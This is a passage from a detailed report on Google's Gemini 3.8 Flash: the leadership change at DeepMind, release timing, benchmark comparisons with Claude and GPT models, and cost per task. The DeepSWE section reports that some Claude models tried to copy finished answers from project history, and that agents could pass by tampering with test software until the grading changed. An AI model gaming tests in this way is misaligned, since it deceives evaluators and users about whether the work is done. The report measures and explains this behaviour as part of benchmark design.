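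Insiders have a reason to play down a sudden change of leadership, particularly when the share price has just fallen. Pearl noted how quickly they came forward to say that Hassabis had long been on his way out. The Reuters report of June 2025 is useful because it was written too early to be an attempt to calm investors in August 2026. It confirms Kavukcuoglu's promotion, but not how much of Hassabis's work he had taken over.

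The work on coding also began before the change of leadership. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google had been directing more of its researchers' time and computing power to coding since the beginning of 2026. Google set up its coding team in April. When Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May, Vinyals said the release focused "primarily on coding", in a conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. That release came more than two months before Hassabis stepped aside. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Axios reported Google was promoting for coding, followed eight days after the change.

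The dates also weaken the idea that a scientist neglected coding and his successor fixed the problem. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan traced Google's mistakes to the summer of 2025, when the company was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chatbots. By Cai's account, Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of the models at about that time, so he presided over at least part of the neglect as well as the recovery.

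Kavukcuoglu has partly admitted this. In an interview quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, he said that after Gemini 3 the lab had been "sort of walking around" the move from a model to an agent before it decided to tackle it directly. He said the lab learned a lot about training an agent that can write software and then moved faster.

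### What fits into four weeks?

Google released 3.8 Flash only 28 days after the announcement. Its staff were already trying a preview on Jetski when Business Insider reported on it in late August, so a working version existed within about 23 days of the change.

Google was updating 3.7 Flash, which it had ready for release only eight days into the new arrangement. Creating a large model from nothing would have been hard in so little time, because developers have to assemble the data, pre-train the model, train it further on particular skills and test it. Pre-training alone can take months.

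In the interview quoted in Search Engine Journal, Kavukcuoglu said that much of the work behind 3.6 and 3.7 Flash had begun at least a year earlier. Teams pursued several lines of research in parallel and added the successful ones to a model when they were ready. While working on 3.6 Flash, they could already see what 3.7 might become. He did not discuss 3.8 Flash, but a model built on 3.7 uses the same research.

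A few weeks could still be enough for a useful upgrade. Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several research teams can try different approaches at once, according to the Journal's sources, as reported in Fortune. Between 5 August and the preview, Google could have run another round of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, compared the results and picked the best version. The new management could also have decided when to stop improving the model and ship it. But Google very probably decided to take coding seriously before 5 August.

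### Cause, accelerator or common origin

The change of leadership almost certainly did not cause the model, though "no accident" could be read that way. Google had committed people and computing power to coding months earlier, and the person who took over in August had been directing Gemini throughout.

It could also mean that the change sped up a release that was coming anyway, a possibility that is harder to dismiss. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now had the final say on the lab's major decisions. One of Cai's sources said leaders in Google's cloud division expected his appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce AI chips, and an executive told Albergotti that people at Google thought the change would accelerate development. Both expectations came from people who had reason to welcome the change, before anyone could observe its effects.

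The release dates show at most a small acceleration after the change of leadership. Google released 3.6 Flash about nine weeks after 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash 23 days later, and 3.8 Flash 20 days after that. The largest drop came with 3.7 Flash, and 15 of those 23 days fell before the change. If Google had kept to 23 days, 3.8 Flash would have come out on 5 September instead of 2 September, so only three days are left to attribute to the new management. This comparison is crude because three intervals are too few to establish a trend.

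On the July earnings call, two weeks before the reshuffle, Pichai had also promised almost monthly releases. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that the lab's daily work would stay the same, three of Cai's sources said. The teams they were moving out of DeepMind were nontechnical. If anything, the loss of two of Gemini's technical leaders might have slowed the work for a while.

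In an interview published in November, Kavukcuoglu said that launches had sped up partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This could explain the faster pace without the change of leadership. But it doesn't rule out an effect of the reshuffle, because few executives would publicly attribute such a change to their own promotion.

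The evidence favours the remaining possibility, that the model and the change of leadership had the same cause. Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, its flagship was late, and Brin and Pichai both wanted the company to move faster. That pressure led Google to concentrate on coding and probably also encouraged it to put Kavukcuoglu formally in charge. Cai's interviews link the reorganisation directly to Google's effort to regain the lead in models. One engineer quoted by Nolan thought that Google's "big internal debacle" over its models might have sped up the shift of power, and said that the company's usual remedy for something underperforming is a huge reorganisation. On this view, trouble with coding helped bring about the change of leadership, which is nearly the reverse of Pearl's argument.

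This explanation fits Kavukcuoglu's promotion better than Hassabis's wish to leave. Google did not attribute the change to the late models. If Albergotti's sources are right, Hassabis would have wanted to spend more time on science even if Gemini had been ahead of its competitors. Competition may still explain why the handover became official that August.

A launch plan for 3.8 Flash dated before 5 August would largely settle whether the change of leadership brought the release forward. Records of when the model's training began and how Google divided its chips before and after that date would largely settle it too. An account of Hassabis objecting to a release would make Pearl's version much more convincing. Google has published nothing of this kind, and it declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's role and DeepMind's restructuring.

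The change may have mattered more for later models. Two of Cai's sources said that coding had lacked resources partly because Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. After August, Gemini had fewer project leaders, and Kavukcuoglu could overrule them. 3.8 Flash was too far along to benefit, so any benefit would appear in models that Google planned after the reshuffle.

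## How good is Gemini 3.8 Flash at writing software?

Google's best evidence for the coding ability of Gemini 3.8 Flash was its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark made by Datacurve. It scored 73.7 per cent, just below Claude Opus 5's 74 per cent, according to the Google figures in Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026). In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger model that Google was still offering as its Pro version, had scored only 12 per cent. However, 3.8 Flash trailed the leading models on several other tests of programming and office work, sometimes by a wide margin.

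### How DeepSWE works

Many coding benchmarks reuse changes that programmers made to public software. The solutions are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. Datacurve commissioned 113 new tasks instead. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk on Datacurve's behalf, Shi (2026) said that the task writers are often core contributors to the software they write tasks for. The tasks cover 91 code repositories (each holds a project's files and their change history) in five programming languages: TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go.

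The agent starts each attempt with a short request and a copy of the repository in a sealed environment without internet access. The request describes what the software should do, but not which files to change. Shi gave the example of a program that has to support two kinds of hooks, which are pieces of code that the program runs at set moments. A synchronous hook finishes before the program moves on, while an asynchronous one finishes later and the program has to wait for it. The agent reads the files, edits them, runs whatever checks it chooses, and then commits its changes, saving them to the repository's history.

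The tasks are large. Datacurve reports that its own solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for the older benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Agents changed seven files on average.

Hidden tests then run the changed software and check its behaviour. For the hooks, one test could call a synchronous hook and another could call an asynchronous hook that takes a hundredth of a second, to check whether the program waits for it to finish. The tests don't depend on how the agent names or arranges its code, so any solution that works should pass. There is no partial credit, so an agent that handles synchronous hooks but forgets the asynchronous ones fails. Shi reported that Claude models left out part of a request like this in about two thirds of the runs that Datacurve examined.

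Every model uses the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts all 113 tasks four times. The score is the share of those 452 attempts that pass. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says that an attempt fails if the agent runs out of time or fills its context window, but that attempts cut short by a fault at the model's provider don't count.

Datacurve published the benchmark on 26 May 2026 and revised it in June. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that the tasks stayed the same but the grading became stricter. The company now applies only the agent's committed changes to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the testing software. Datacurve also repaired tasks that had broken because outside software changed, and removed some tests that gave unpredictable results.

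The new version also hides any later history of the project, where an agent might find a finished solution to copy. Shi said that in runs that included SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer from the history 25 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for Gemini models. Datacurve checked the DeepSWE projects and found that none had contained anything similar to copy, so this kind of cheating probably didn't distort the earlier scores.

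### A gap of one or two attempts

Google compared the two models at their highest settings, which Fortune reported were high effort for Gemini 3.8 Flash and maximum effort for Claude Opus 5. Gemini's default is medium, so a programmer who doesn't change the setting is using a weaker version than the one that scored 73.7 per cent.

*Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces the rest of Google's launch table. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7 per cent, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra 69.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 53.8. Doshi and Popa's statement that 3.8 Flash "outperforms most larger frontier models" on the benchmark is based on these figures.

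A difference of 0.3 points is one or two attempts out of 452, which is too small to show which model is better. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a score *p*, which is roughly how far luck typically moves it, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/452). For *p* = 0.737 this is 0.021, or about 2.1 points, and it is nearly the same for Opus 5. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points, which is ten times the difference itself. The results are compatible with anything from Opus 5 being 6 points better to Gemini being 5 points better.

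The two models therefore can't be ranked on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored too close to them to rank, and even Terra, four points lower, might be as good. Only Sonnet 5 is clearly worse. On launch day one developer saw 3.8 Flash at the top of Datacurve's public leaderboard, above Opus 5, although Google's table had Opus 5 ahead.

The true uncertainty is larger, because four attempts at the same task are not independent. Suppose a model passes 83 of the tasks every time and fails the other 30 every time. It scores 73.5 per cent, but the second, third and fourth runs add no information, so we have only 113 independent results. The standard error is then √(0.735 × 0.265/113), or about 4.2 points, twice the earlier figure. In general, if *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same task, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + 3*r*), which is 1 for independent attempts and 2 for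 identical ones.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, an analysis of 36,289 graded attempts, fitted a formula that scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and predicts success mainly from the gap between the two. On attempts not used to fit it, the formula rated a passing attempt as more likely to pass than a failing one about 85 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from telling strong models from weak ones, but some must come from telling hard tasks from easy ones, and a task that is hard for a model on the first run is still hard on the fourth.

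Datacurve's published error ranges also suggest that a model's runs agree with each other more than they would by chance, although four runs are too few to measure this well. The ranges measure how much a model's score varies between runs. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code, which scored 31 per cent, the range is only 1 point either side, whereas independent attempts would give a standard error of 2.2 points. The ranges don't measure how a model would do on a different set of 113 tasks, which is what a programmer with other work would want to know. Fortune noted that the ranges for Gemini and Opus overlapped, and they would overlap more if they accounted for the choice of tasks.

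Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Comparing the models task by task would therefore be more precise, but a gap of one or two attempts would almost certainly still be too small to rank them.

### From 12 to 74 per cent

Google's progress on DeepSWE is much clearer than how it compares with Anthropic. The early scores come from the first leaderboard, in Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, and from the June revision. Google supplied the later scores, including those in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for the August release.

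| Model | Benchmark version | Effort | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | Not given | 5% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | Not given | 10% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | High | 12% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | Medium | 28% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.1 | Medium | 37% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.1 | Not given | 48.6% | Google DeepMind |
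| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.1 | Not given | 65.3% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | High | 73.7% | Android Authority |

Not all of the rise comes from better models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 28 to 37 per cent when Datacurve changed the benchmark, the largest shift among the ten model settings it ran on both versions. Comparing the original score with 3.8 Flash's 73.7 per cent would therefore exaggerate the improvement. Even the comparison with 37 per cent is uneven, because Datacurve ran 3.5 Flash at medium effort, while 3.8 Flash used its highest setting.

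The biggest gain between neighbouring models in the later part of the table came in August, when Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16.7 points more than 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that the press associated with Google's turn to coding, added another 8.4 points, about half as much. Assuming independent attempts, the 8.4-point gain is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real.

DeepSWE lets agents decide whether to write their own tests. Shi reported that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 did so in most of their attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. This may have held the older Gemini models back, because an agent that tests its work can find mistakes before submitting it. Gemini 3.8 Flash tends to work harder, which would fit with more testing, and Fortune reported that it took more steps per task than Opus 5. Google hasn't said how often the model writes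 its own tests.

### Objections to DeepSWE

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, the independent programmer June Kim (2026) tested the reference solution for each of the benchmark's 113 tasks, at a total cost of less than a dollar. All of them failed at first because Kim's set-up lacked a component. After Kim fixed that, 109 passed. The other four failed even when Kim reran them one at a time, and Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the surrounding software was out of date.

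If those four tasks are impossible to pass, the highest possible score is 96.5 per cent. That affects all the models about equally, so it hardly matters for the comparison with Opus 5. Kim audited the first version, and two weeks later Datacurve fixed outdated software and unreliable tests on some tasks, which may well have included these four.

Kim's objection about the harness is more serious. DeepSWE runs both Opus and Gemini in mini-SWE-agent instead of Claude Code and Antigravity. Datacurve had claimed that models do at least as well in mini-SWE-agent as in their makers' own harnesses, but Kim objected that it had too little evidence. Datacurve had tested this on ten tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, running each combination of model and harness once per task. For a model that passes 70 per cent of the time, the standard error on ten attempts is about 14 points, so the test could have reliably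 detected only a very large difference.

On another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harness does seem to affect scores. The official leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4 per cent in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2 per cent in Terminus 2, a neutral harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 per cent in Claude Code and 74.6 per cent in Terminus 2. A gain of that size would put Opus 5 ahead of 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE, unless Antigravity raised Gemini's score by as much. The shared harness is a sensible way to compare the models alone, but a programmer choosing between products gets the model and the harness together.

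Code can pass DeepSWE's tests and still be hard to maintain. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out that the benchmark doesn't check for this, and called it one of the main complaints about current models. Google's previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 43.6 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1, which rates the quality of production code. That was slightly above Claude Sonnet 5. Google published that score, but Zeeb's copy of the launch table for 3.8 Flash has no FrontierCode result.

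Shi conceded that the mix of tasks is lopsided. Most involve building something substantial, and few involve tracking down a bug or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Working programmers spend a great deal of their time on both. Datacurve would also like to add AI judges to the tests so that it can make its requests less specific and accept a wider range of solutions.

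Datacurve sells training data meant to improve models at coding, and it has helped AI companies track their models on DeepSWE. It benefits when those companies cite its benchmark, which is a reason to welcome outside audits such as Kim's. These audits are possible because Datacurve publishes the tasks, the tests and the record of every attempt.

Publishing the answers also lets a company train on them. One commenter in the launch-day discussion believed that all AI companies tune their models to benchmarks, and suspected Google of doing so here because earlier Gemini models had seemed much weaker than Claude or GPT at this kind of work. According to Google DeepMind, the model's knowledge ends in March 2026, two months before DeepSWE came out, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the bulk of its training data. Later stages of training could still have used newer material. Google may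 also have trained the model on many tasks of the same type, which is legitimate but would raise its DeepSWE score more than its usefulness for other work.

### Conflicting scores on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests AI agents on difficult tasks in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. In Google's launch table, 3.8 Flash came first with 89.4 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 89.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 88.8. Google Cloud's developer guide lists 3.8 Flash's score as 90.8 per cent.

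Google's figures for the predecessor vary more. The same guide lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 81.6 per cent, whereas Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists 85.1 and the model card 85.8. The new model's improvement is 9.2 points using the first guide's figures, but only 3.6 when the launch table is compared with the earlier model card. Different harnesses, effort settings or test runs could explain the discrepancy. The larger gain had been the best support for the insiders' claim of a "significantly" upgraded coder, and the smaller one makes "significantly" look like an overstatement.

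An outside test reversed Google's ranking. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard from a firm that evaluates models, lists 3.8 Flash eighth with 81.3 per cent, behind Opus 5 with 84.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 85.8. The official leaderboard reports error ranges of about 2 points for similar scores, so some of the gap between 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 may be due to chance. Vals AI's test is still better evidence of the models' order than Google's table, because the firm ran all three in the same harness, Terminus 2, and wasn't launching any of them.

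Gemini 3.8 Flash improved by only 1.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If models can't pass the broken tasks, even a very good one can't score much above 70 per cent, and scores near that limit will be close together. The small gain is therefore weaker evidence against 3.8 Flash than it appears.

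Google's own table shows a clearer weakness on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long jobs of a more general kind. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1 per cent, against 51.8 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 55.8 per cent, according to Forkast. Gemini 3.7 Flash had scored 11.2 per cent, so Google was improving quickly here too, but it started much further behind. On OSWorld-2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, 3.8 Flash scored 59 per cent, against 75.4 per cent for Opus 5.

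### Tenth place on a broad index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gave the model 59 at high effort, up from 56 for 3.7 Flash. It scored 57 at medium effort and 52 at low effort. Most of the gain came from tests in which the model acts as an agent: Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic office tasks called GDPval-AA, and a simulated banking service, where its score rose by 12 points to 45 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also credited that model's 4-point rise mainly to agentic tests, including a gain of 8 points on Terminal-Bench.

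3.8 Flash scored 59 on the index, making it Google's best model there but only tenth overall, Fortune reported the day after the launch. Developers discussing the release noted that Claude Opus 5 also scored 59 at medium effort, 61 at high and 63 at maximum. 3.8 Flash was therefore four points behind Opus 5's maximum-effort score, although the two models tied on DeepSWE at their top settings.

The two results are compatible because an index averages scores for different abilities. For example, on an index of four equally weighted tests, one model might score 74, 60, 50 and 52 and another 74, 66, 57 and 55. They tie on the first test, which might be coding, but average 59 and 63. When many models score within a few points of each other, a four-point gap can also put one model several places below the other in the ranking.

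Office work is one area where 3.8 Flash fell behind. Its Elo rating on GDPval-AA was 1545, compared with 1824 for Opus 5. That gap means Opus 5 should win about five out of six comparisons between the two.

The difference may arise partly because some skills are easier to train than others. Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade the model's work, and it is easier to write a program that checks whether software works than one that recognises a good business report. Google had focused on coding all year, and DeepSWE tasks, which have clear goals and automatic tests, are close to the kind of exercise where this training works best.

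### What programmers thought of it

Early opinions from outside Google were mixed. On Hacker News, where discussion began within an hour of the launch, one developer wrote that the model felt much more capable than 3.7 Flash. Several were impressed by its speed, which Artificial Analysis measured at about 300 tokens a second. Another found that the speed was wasted in Antigravity, which kept stopping to ask for approval and ended up slower than its rivals.

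Some of the complaints were about earlier Flash models. One developer called them "reckless" for coding and preferred the much older Claude Opus 4.6. Another used Flash for prototypes but said that GPT-5.6 Sol "crushes" 3.7 Flash in all but tiny codebases. A third agreed that Flash was reckless but blamed Antigravity rather than the model. Hardly anyone could have given 3.8 Flash a long task by then, so these comments are better evidence of Gemini's reputation among programmers than of the new model's quality.

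The model did well on the small jobs Willison gave it on its first day, but they were far shorter than a DeepSWE task. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was tested more systematically in August, when the project behind the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) added that model to its coding benchmark. The project ran every model at the default effort and published the commands, code changes and verdicts from its first two rounds. The same test of 3.8 Flash would use medium effort, its default, which is closer to what most customers get than the highest settings used in Google's comparison.

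Google's engineers had used the model for longer, and they reportedly preferred it to Claude Opus. Their opinion could be valuable, since they work on large, difficult codebases that benchmarks imitate poorly. But the sources are unnamed, and neither report describes how the engineers compared the models. They tried 3.8 Flash in Jetski, which Google may have adapted to its own models. Because Google restricted the use of Claude Code, many of them may also have had little recent experience with Opus in that harness, which suits it best.

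The engineers' reported preference for Gemini over Opus is only weak evidence that Gemini is better at writing software. Insiders might also have reported it if the two models were equally good and Gemini was faster, or if the enthusiasts were the ones who talked to reporters. The claim is easy to believe if the engineers meant an older Opus, because Opus 4.8 scored 59 per cent on DeepSWE at maximum effort, well below 3.8 Flash. If they meant Opus 5, they preferred Gemini to a model that matched it on DeepSWE and beat it in Vals AI's test.

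## Why did Google release a small model before its flagship?

Google meant to release the small model first and the large one about a month later. On 19 May 2026 it launched Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference. Google wrote in the launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, that it was already using the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to "rolling it out next month". But the next three main-line Gemini models were also Flash models, ending with 3.8 Flash in September. Customers who wanted a large Gemini model still had to use 3.1 Pro, from February.

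### The model that missed June

In May, at a briefing before the conference, Pichai said that 3.5 Pro was "showing great improvements" and would reach everyone the next month, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). Google did not release it in June. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule because the model fell short of internal goals in coding. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* adds that people had widely expected the upgrade at the May conference, which probably explains why a model promised for June was already "months" late by mid-July.

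Google had promised to release the model in June, but one of Bloomberg's sources said that Google changed Gemini's training data late that month to improve its coding, and that the results were disappointing. Li took this as a sign that development had been reset after the conference. That may be too strong, because a developer can add new data late in training without starting over, and the source didn't say at which stage Google added it.

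Google confirmed only part of this. On the day of Bloomberg's story, Babu quoted a spokesperson in Reuters as saying the company was testing "3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model, and other models with partners". The upgraded Flash came out five days later as 3.6 Flash. The next day, Pichai (2026) told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that 3.5 Pro was "currently in testing" and that Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4, its next generation. When Google released 3.7 Flash in August, it declined to discuss the fate of 3.5 Pro with Axios. Fortune found that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September.

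The only sources for the cancellation are unnamed, and the accounts differ. According to Fortune's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, Google discarded internal candidates, meaning trained versions it was considering for release, because they improved too little on Flash. Mehta, relaying the same story, wrote that Google had scrapped 3.5 Pro, but a team can reject several candidates and still ship the next. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a newsletter for investors in the chip industry, had already written on 7 August that Google had "silently canceled" the model, without saying how they knew. They also passed on industry chatter that it was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was by then several versions old.

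Mehta's version looks right in hindsight. *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reports that by 13 October Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon, a next-generation model, to developers, businesses and Gemini app users. Google then had little reason to release 3.5 Pro.

The reported reason for rejecting the Pro candidates is plausible because Flash kept getting better. A Pro model costs more to run, so customers will pay for it only if it is clearly better than Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37 per cent on DeepSWE at medium effort, and 3.7 Flash scored 65.3 per cent in August. A Pro candidate that scored 55 per cent, for example, would have clearly beaten Flash in May but trailed it by August.

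Government vetting could also have played a part. The spokesperson said in July that Google was "productively engaged with the U.S. government" on model testing. Babu noted that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 after government requests, and that Anthropic had switched off its most advanced models for part of June because of an export control order. Gizmodo described a White House vetting procedure for the biggest models and contrasted them with the smaller Flash. But Google never said that officials had held up 3.5 Pro, and a model that barely improved on Flash would have given them little more to worry about.

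Bloomberg's sources also blamed Google's bureaucracy. Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* quotes a passage in which they said that multiple layers of stakeholders prepare each release and that Google tries to work its AI into a vast range of products, which can cause delays. This can't be the main explanation, because Flash models go into many of the same products and Google still shipped four of them, the last of which reached Search on its first day.

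### Four releases in 106 days

The table lists Google's launch price for each Flash model, per million input and output tokens. It also lists Artificial Analysis's average cost per task to run each model at high effort on its Intelligence Index.

| Model | Released | Price, input / output | Cost per Index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | $1.50 / $9.00 | $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.50 |
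| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | $0.75 / $3.75, introductory | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | $0.75 / $3.75, introductory | $0.58 |

Not every release improved general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gave 3.6 Flash the same Index score as 3.5 Flash, 50. The newer model finished a task in 1.3 minutes instead of 2.7 and cost a little less. It also improved at coding, and Pichai told investors that it had gained more than 10 points on DeepSWE. Kan and colleagues dismissed it as a "bridge model" to fill the gap left by 3.5 Pro.

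The costs in the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because either the tasks or the price must have changed between July and September. Artificial Analysis gave 3.6 Flash an Index score of 50 in July and 52 in September. In September it also reported that 3.8 Flash at low effort cost $0.24 a task, 30 per cent less than 3.6 Flash at high effort. That puts 3.6 Flash at about $0.34 a task, compared with $0.50 in July.

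Flash was not especially cheap when the series began. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, on the day the model was released, that it cost three times as much per token as Gemini 3 Flash and nearly as much as the much larger 3.1 Pro, which cost $2 for input and $12 for output. It also used so many tokens that running the Index cost $1,552, compared with $892 for 3.1 Pro. In July, Freddy Vega, chief executive of the education company Platzi, complained that the current Flash was slower and more expensive than its predecessor and far less capable than competitors' models, The Next Web reported. His team had moved to Anthropic. But Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, said Flash hit "a sweet spot of speed and quality".

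### Cheaper experiments

The most convincing technical reason for Google's run of small models comes from the Journal's sources, who said Flash takes less computing power to modify than Pro, so several teams can experiment on it at once.

Suppose that an experiment on Pro uses as much computing power as five on Flash, and that each idea has a 20 per cent chance of producing a useful gain. With the same computing power, Google could test one idea on Pro or five on Flash. If the five results are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 20 per cent to about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Google hasn't published the real ratio, and its experiments won't be fully independent, since several may run into the same weakness in the data. But a company that can run more experiments should find improvements sooner.

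The teams can then apply some of what they learn on Flash to larger models. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* attributed that model partly to "algorithmic innovations" that the company planned to bring to future models. Google also partly credited AI agents for 3.8 Flash's quick improvement, and Fortune suggested that small models may be easier for agents to improve.

### Scarce chips and growing demand

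Google was short of computing power all summer. Pichai told investors in July that the company was still "supply constrained", and The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* observed that he presented this as a sign of momentum. On the same call, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that starting in the third quarter, Google would rent more capacity from other companies while it built its own, which would reduce its profit margin somewhat. She also raised the year's planned capital spending to $195–205 billion.

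Small models are an advantage when chips are scarce because they need less computing power for each token they produce. Search's AI Mode, which ran on Flash by default, had more than a billion monthly users, according to Pichai. Running a large model there would have taken up chips that Google's cloud customers were waiting for.

The shortage explains the missing flagship less convincingly. Pichai told analysts that frontier model development got priority for Google's own AI chips, ahead of Search, YouTube and cloud customers. If so, the shortage mainly affected Google's ability to serve models, and the company could still have sold a finished 3.5 Pro to a limited number of customers at a high price. Gemini 4 may have competed more strongly for training capacity, since Pichai said Google was putting "a lot of our compute and effort" into it.

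Google had also chosen to sell many of its chips. Kan and colleagues estimated that more than 20 per cent of its chip shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, on top of the chips Anthropic already rented. They argued that Google's cloud division had beaten Gemini in the internal contest for computing power. Their newsletter is scathing about Gemini throughout, and the estimate comes from their own market model, but that estimate fits badly with Pichai's order of priorities.

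Demand was growing. Developers and companies using Google's models through its API used about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier and 10 billion the quarter before that. Kan and colleagues called this a slowdown because quarterly growth had fallen from 60 per cent to 38 per cent, although usage rose by 6 billion tokens a minute both times. Google didn't say how much of the total was Flash. A rise in tokens also doesn't necessarily mean that customers are getting more work done, since some models use more tokens for the same job.

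Price matters so much in large part because of coding agents. A chatbot may answer a question with a few hundred tokens, while an agent can use hundreds of thousands to fix one bug. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that customers should therefore look at cost per task rather than cost per token. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which costs five times as much per token as Opus but makes up much of the difference by solving the same problem with fewer tokens.

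### Five times cheaper than Opus

Fortune reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort cost an average of $2.36 per attempt on DeepSWE, compared with $11.84 for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. These averages include failed attempts, which customers also pay for. Both models produced a working change in about 74% of attempts, so each working change cost about $3.20 with Gemini and $16 with Opus. Gemini used more tokens than Opus but cost a fifth as much because its price per token was much lower.

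These figures leave out the cost of having an engineer check the result. If each attempt costs *c* dollars to run and *h* dollars to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, then each success costs (*c* + *h*)/*p* on average. If checking takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, *h* is $50. A working change then costs about $71 with Gemini and $84 with Opus, so Gemini's cost advantage shrinks from fivefold to 15 per cent.

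Despite its lower price, Gemini can be the more expensive choice on work it fails more often. In Google's own figures, 3.8 Flash scored 19.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Opus 5 scored 51.8 per cent. If attempts there cost the same as on DeepSWE, each success would cost $12 with Gemini and $23 with Opus before anyone checked the work. Adding the same $50 to check each attempt would raise that to $274 with Gemini and $119 with Opus. Opus is cheaper once checking an attempt costs more than about $3, which is less than two minutes of the engineer's time. Flash makes most sense for jobs where the customer's software can test the results automatically, which saves most of that expense.

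### The cost of working harder

Gemini 3.8 Flash costs more to use than 3.7 Flash, although Google charges the same per token. The average cost of an Index task rose from $0.40 to $0.58. Artificial Analysis attributed this to 30 per cent more output tokens, about 48,000 per task, and to more turns in the tests where the model works as an agent. Tasks also took slightly longer, 2.5 minutes instead of 2.2.

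The extra turns seem to have raised the cost more than the extra output did. At $3.75 per million, 3.8 Flash's 48,000 output tokens cost $0.18, so the other $0.40 must be mostly input. The same arithmetic for 3.7 Flash gives $0.14 for about 37,000 output tokens and $0.26 for input. On these rounded averages, output accounts for about 4 cents of the 18-cent rise and input for about 14.

Input costs rise quickly because an agent's model normally has to reread the whole job so far each time the harness calls it. If every step adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* tokens on the first call, 2*k* on the second and *nk* on the *n*th, for a total of *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 2,000 new tokens per step, a 20-step job uses 420,000 input tokens and a 26-step job uses 702,000, so 30 per cent more steps require 67 per cent more input. Google takes 90 per cent off the price of cached input, which is text its servers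 have kept from an earlier call. This makes long jobs much cheaper, but each extra step still makes all the later ones more expensive.

### The price rise in January

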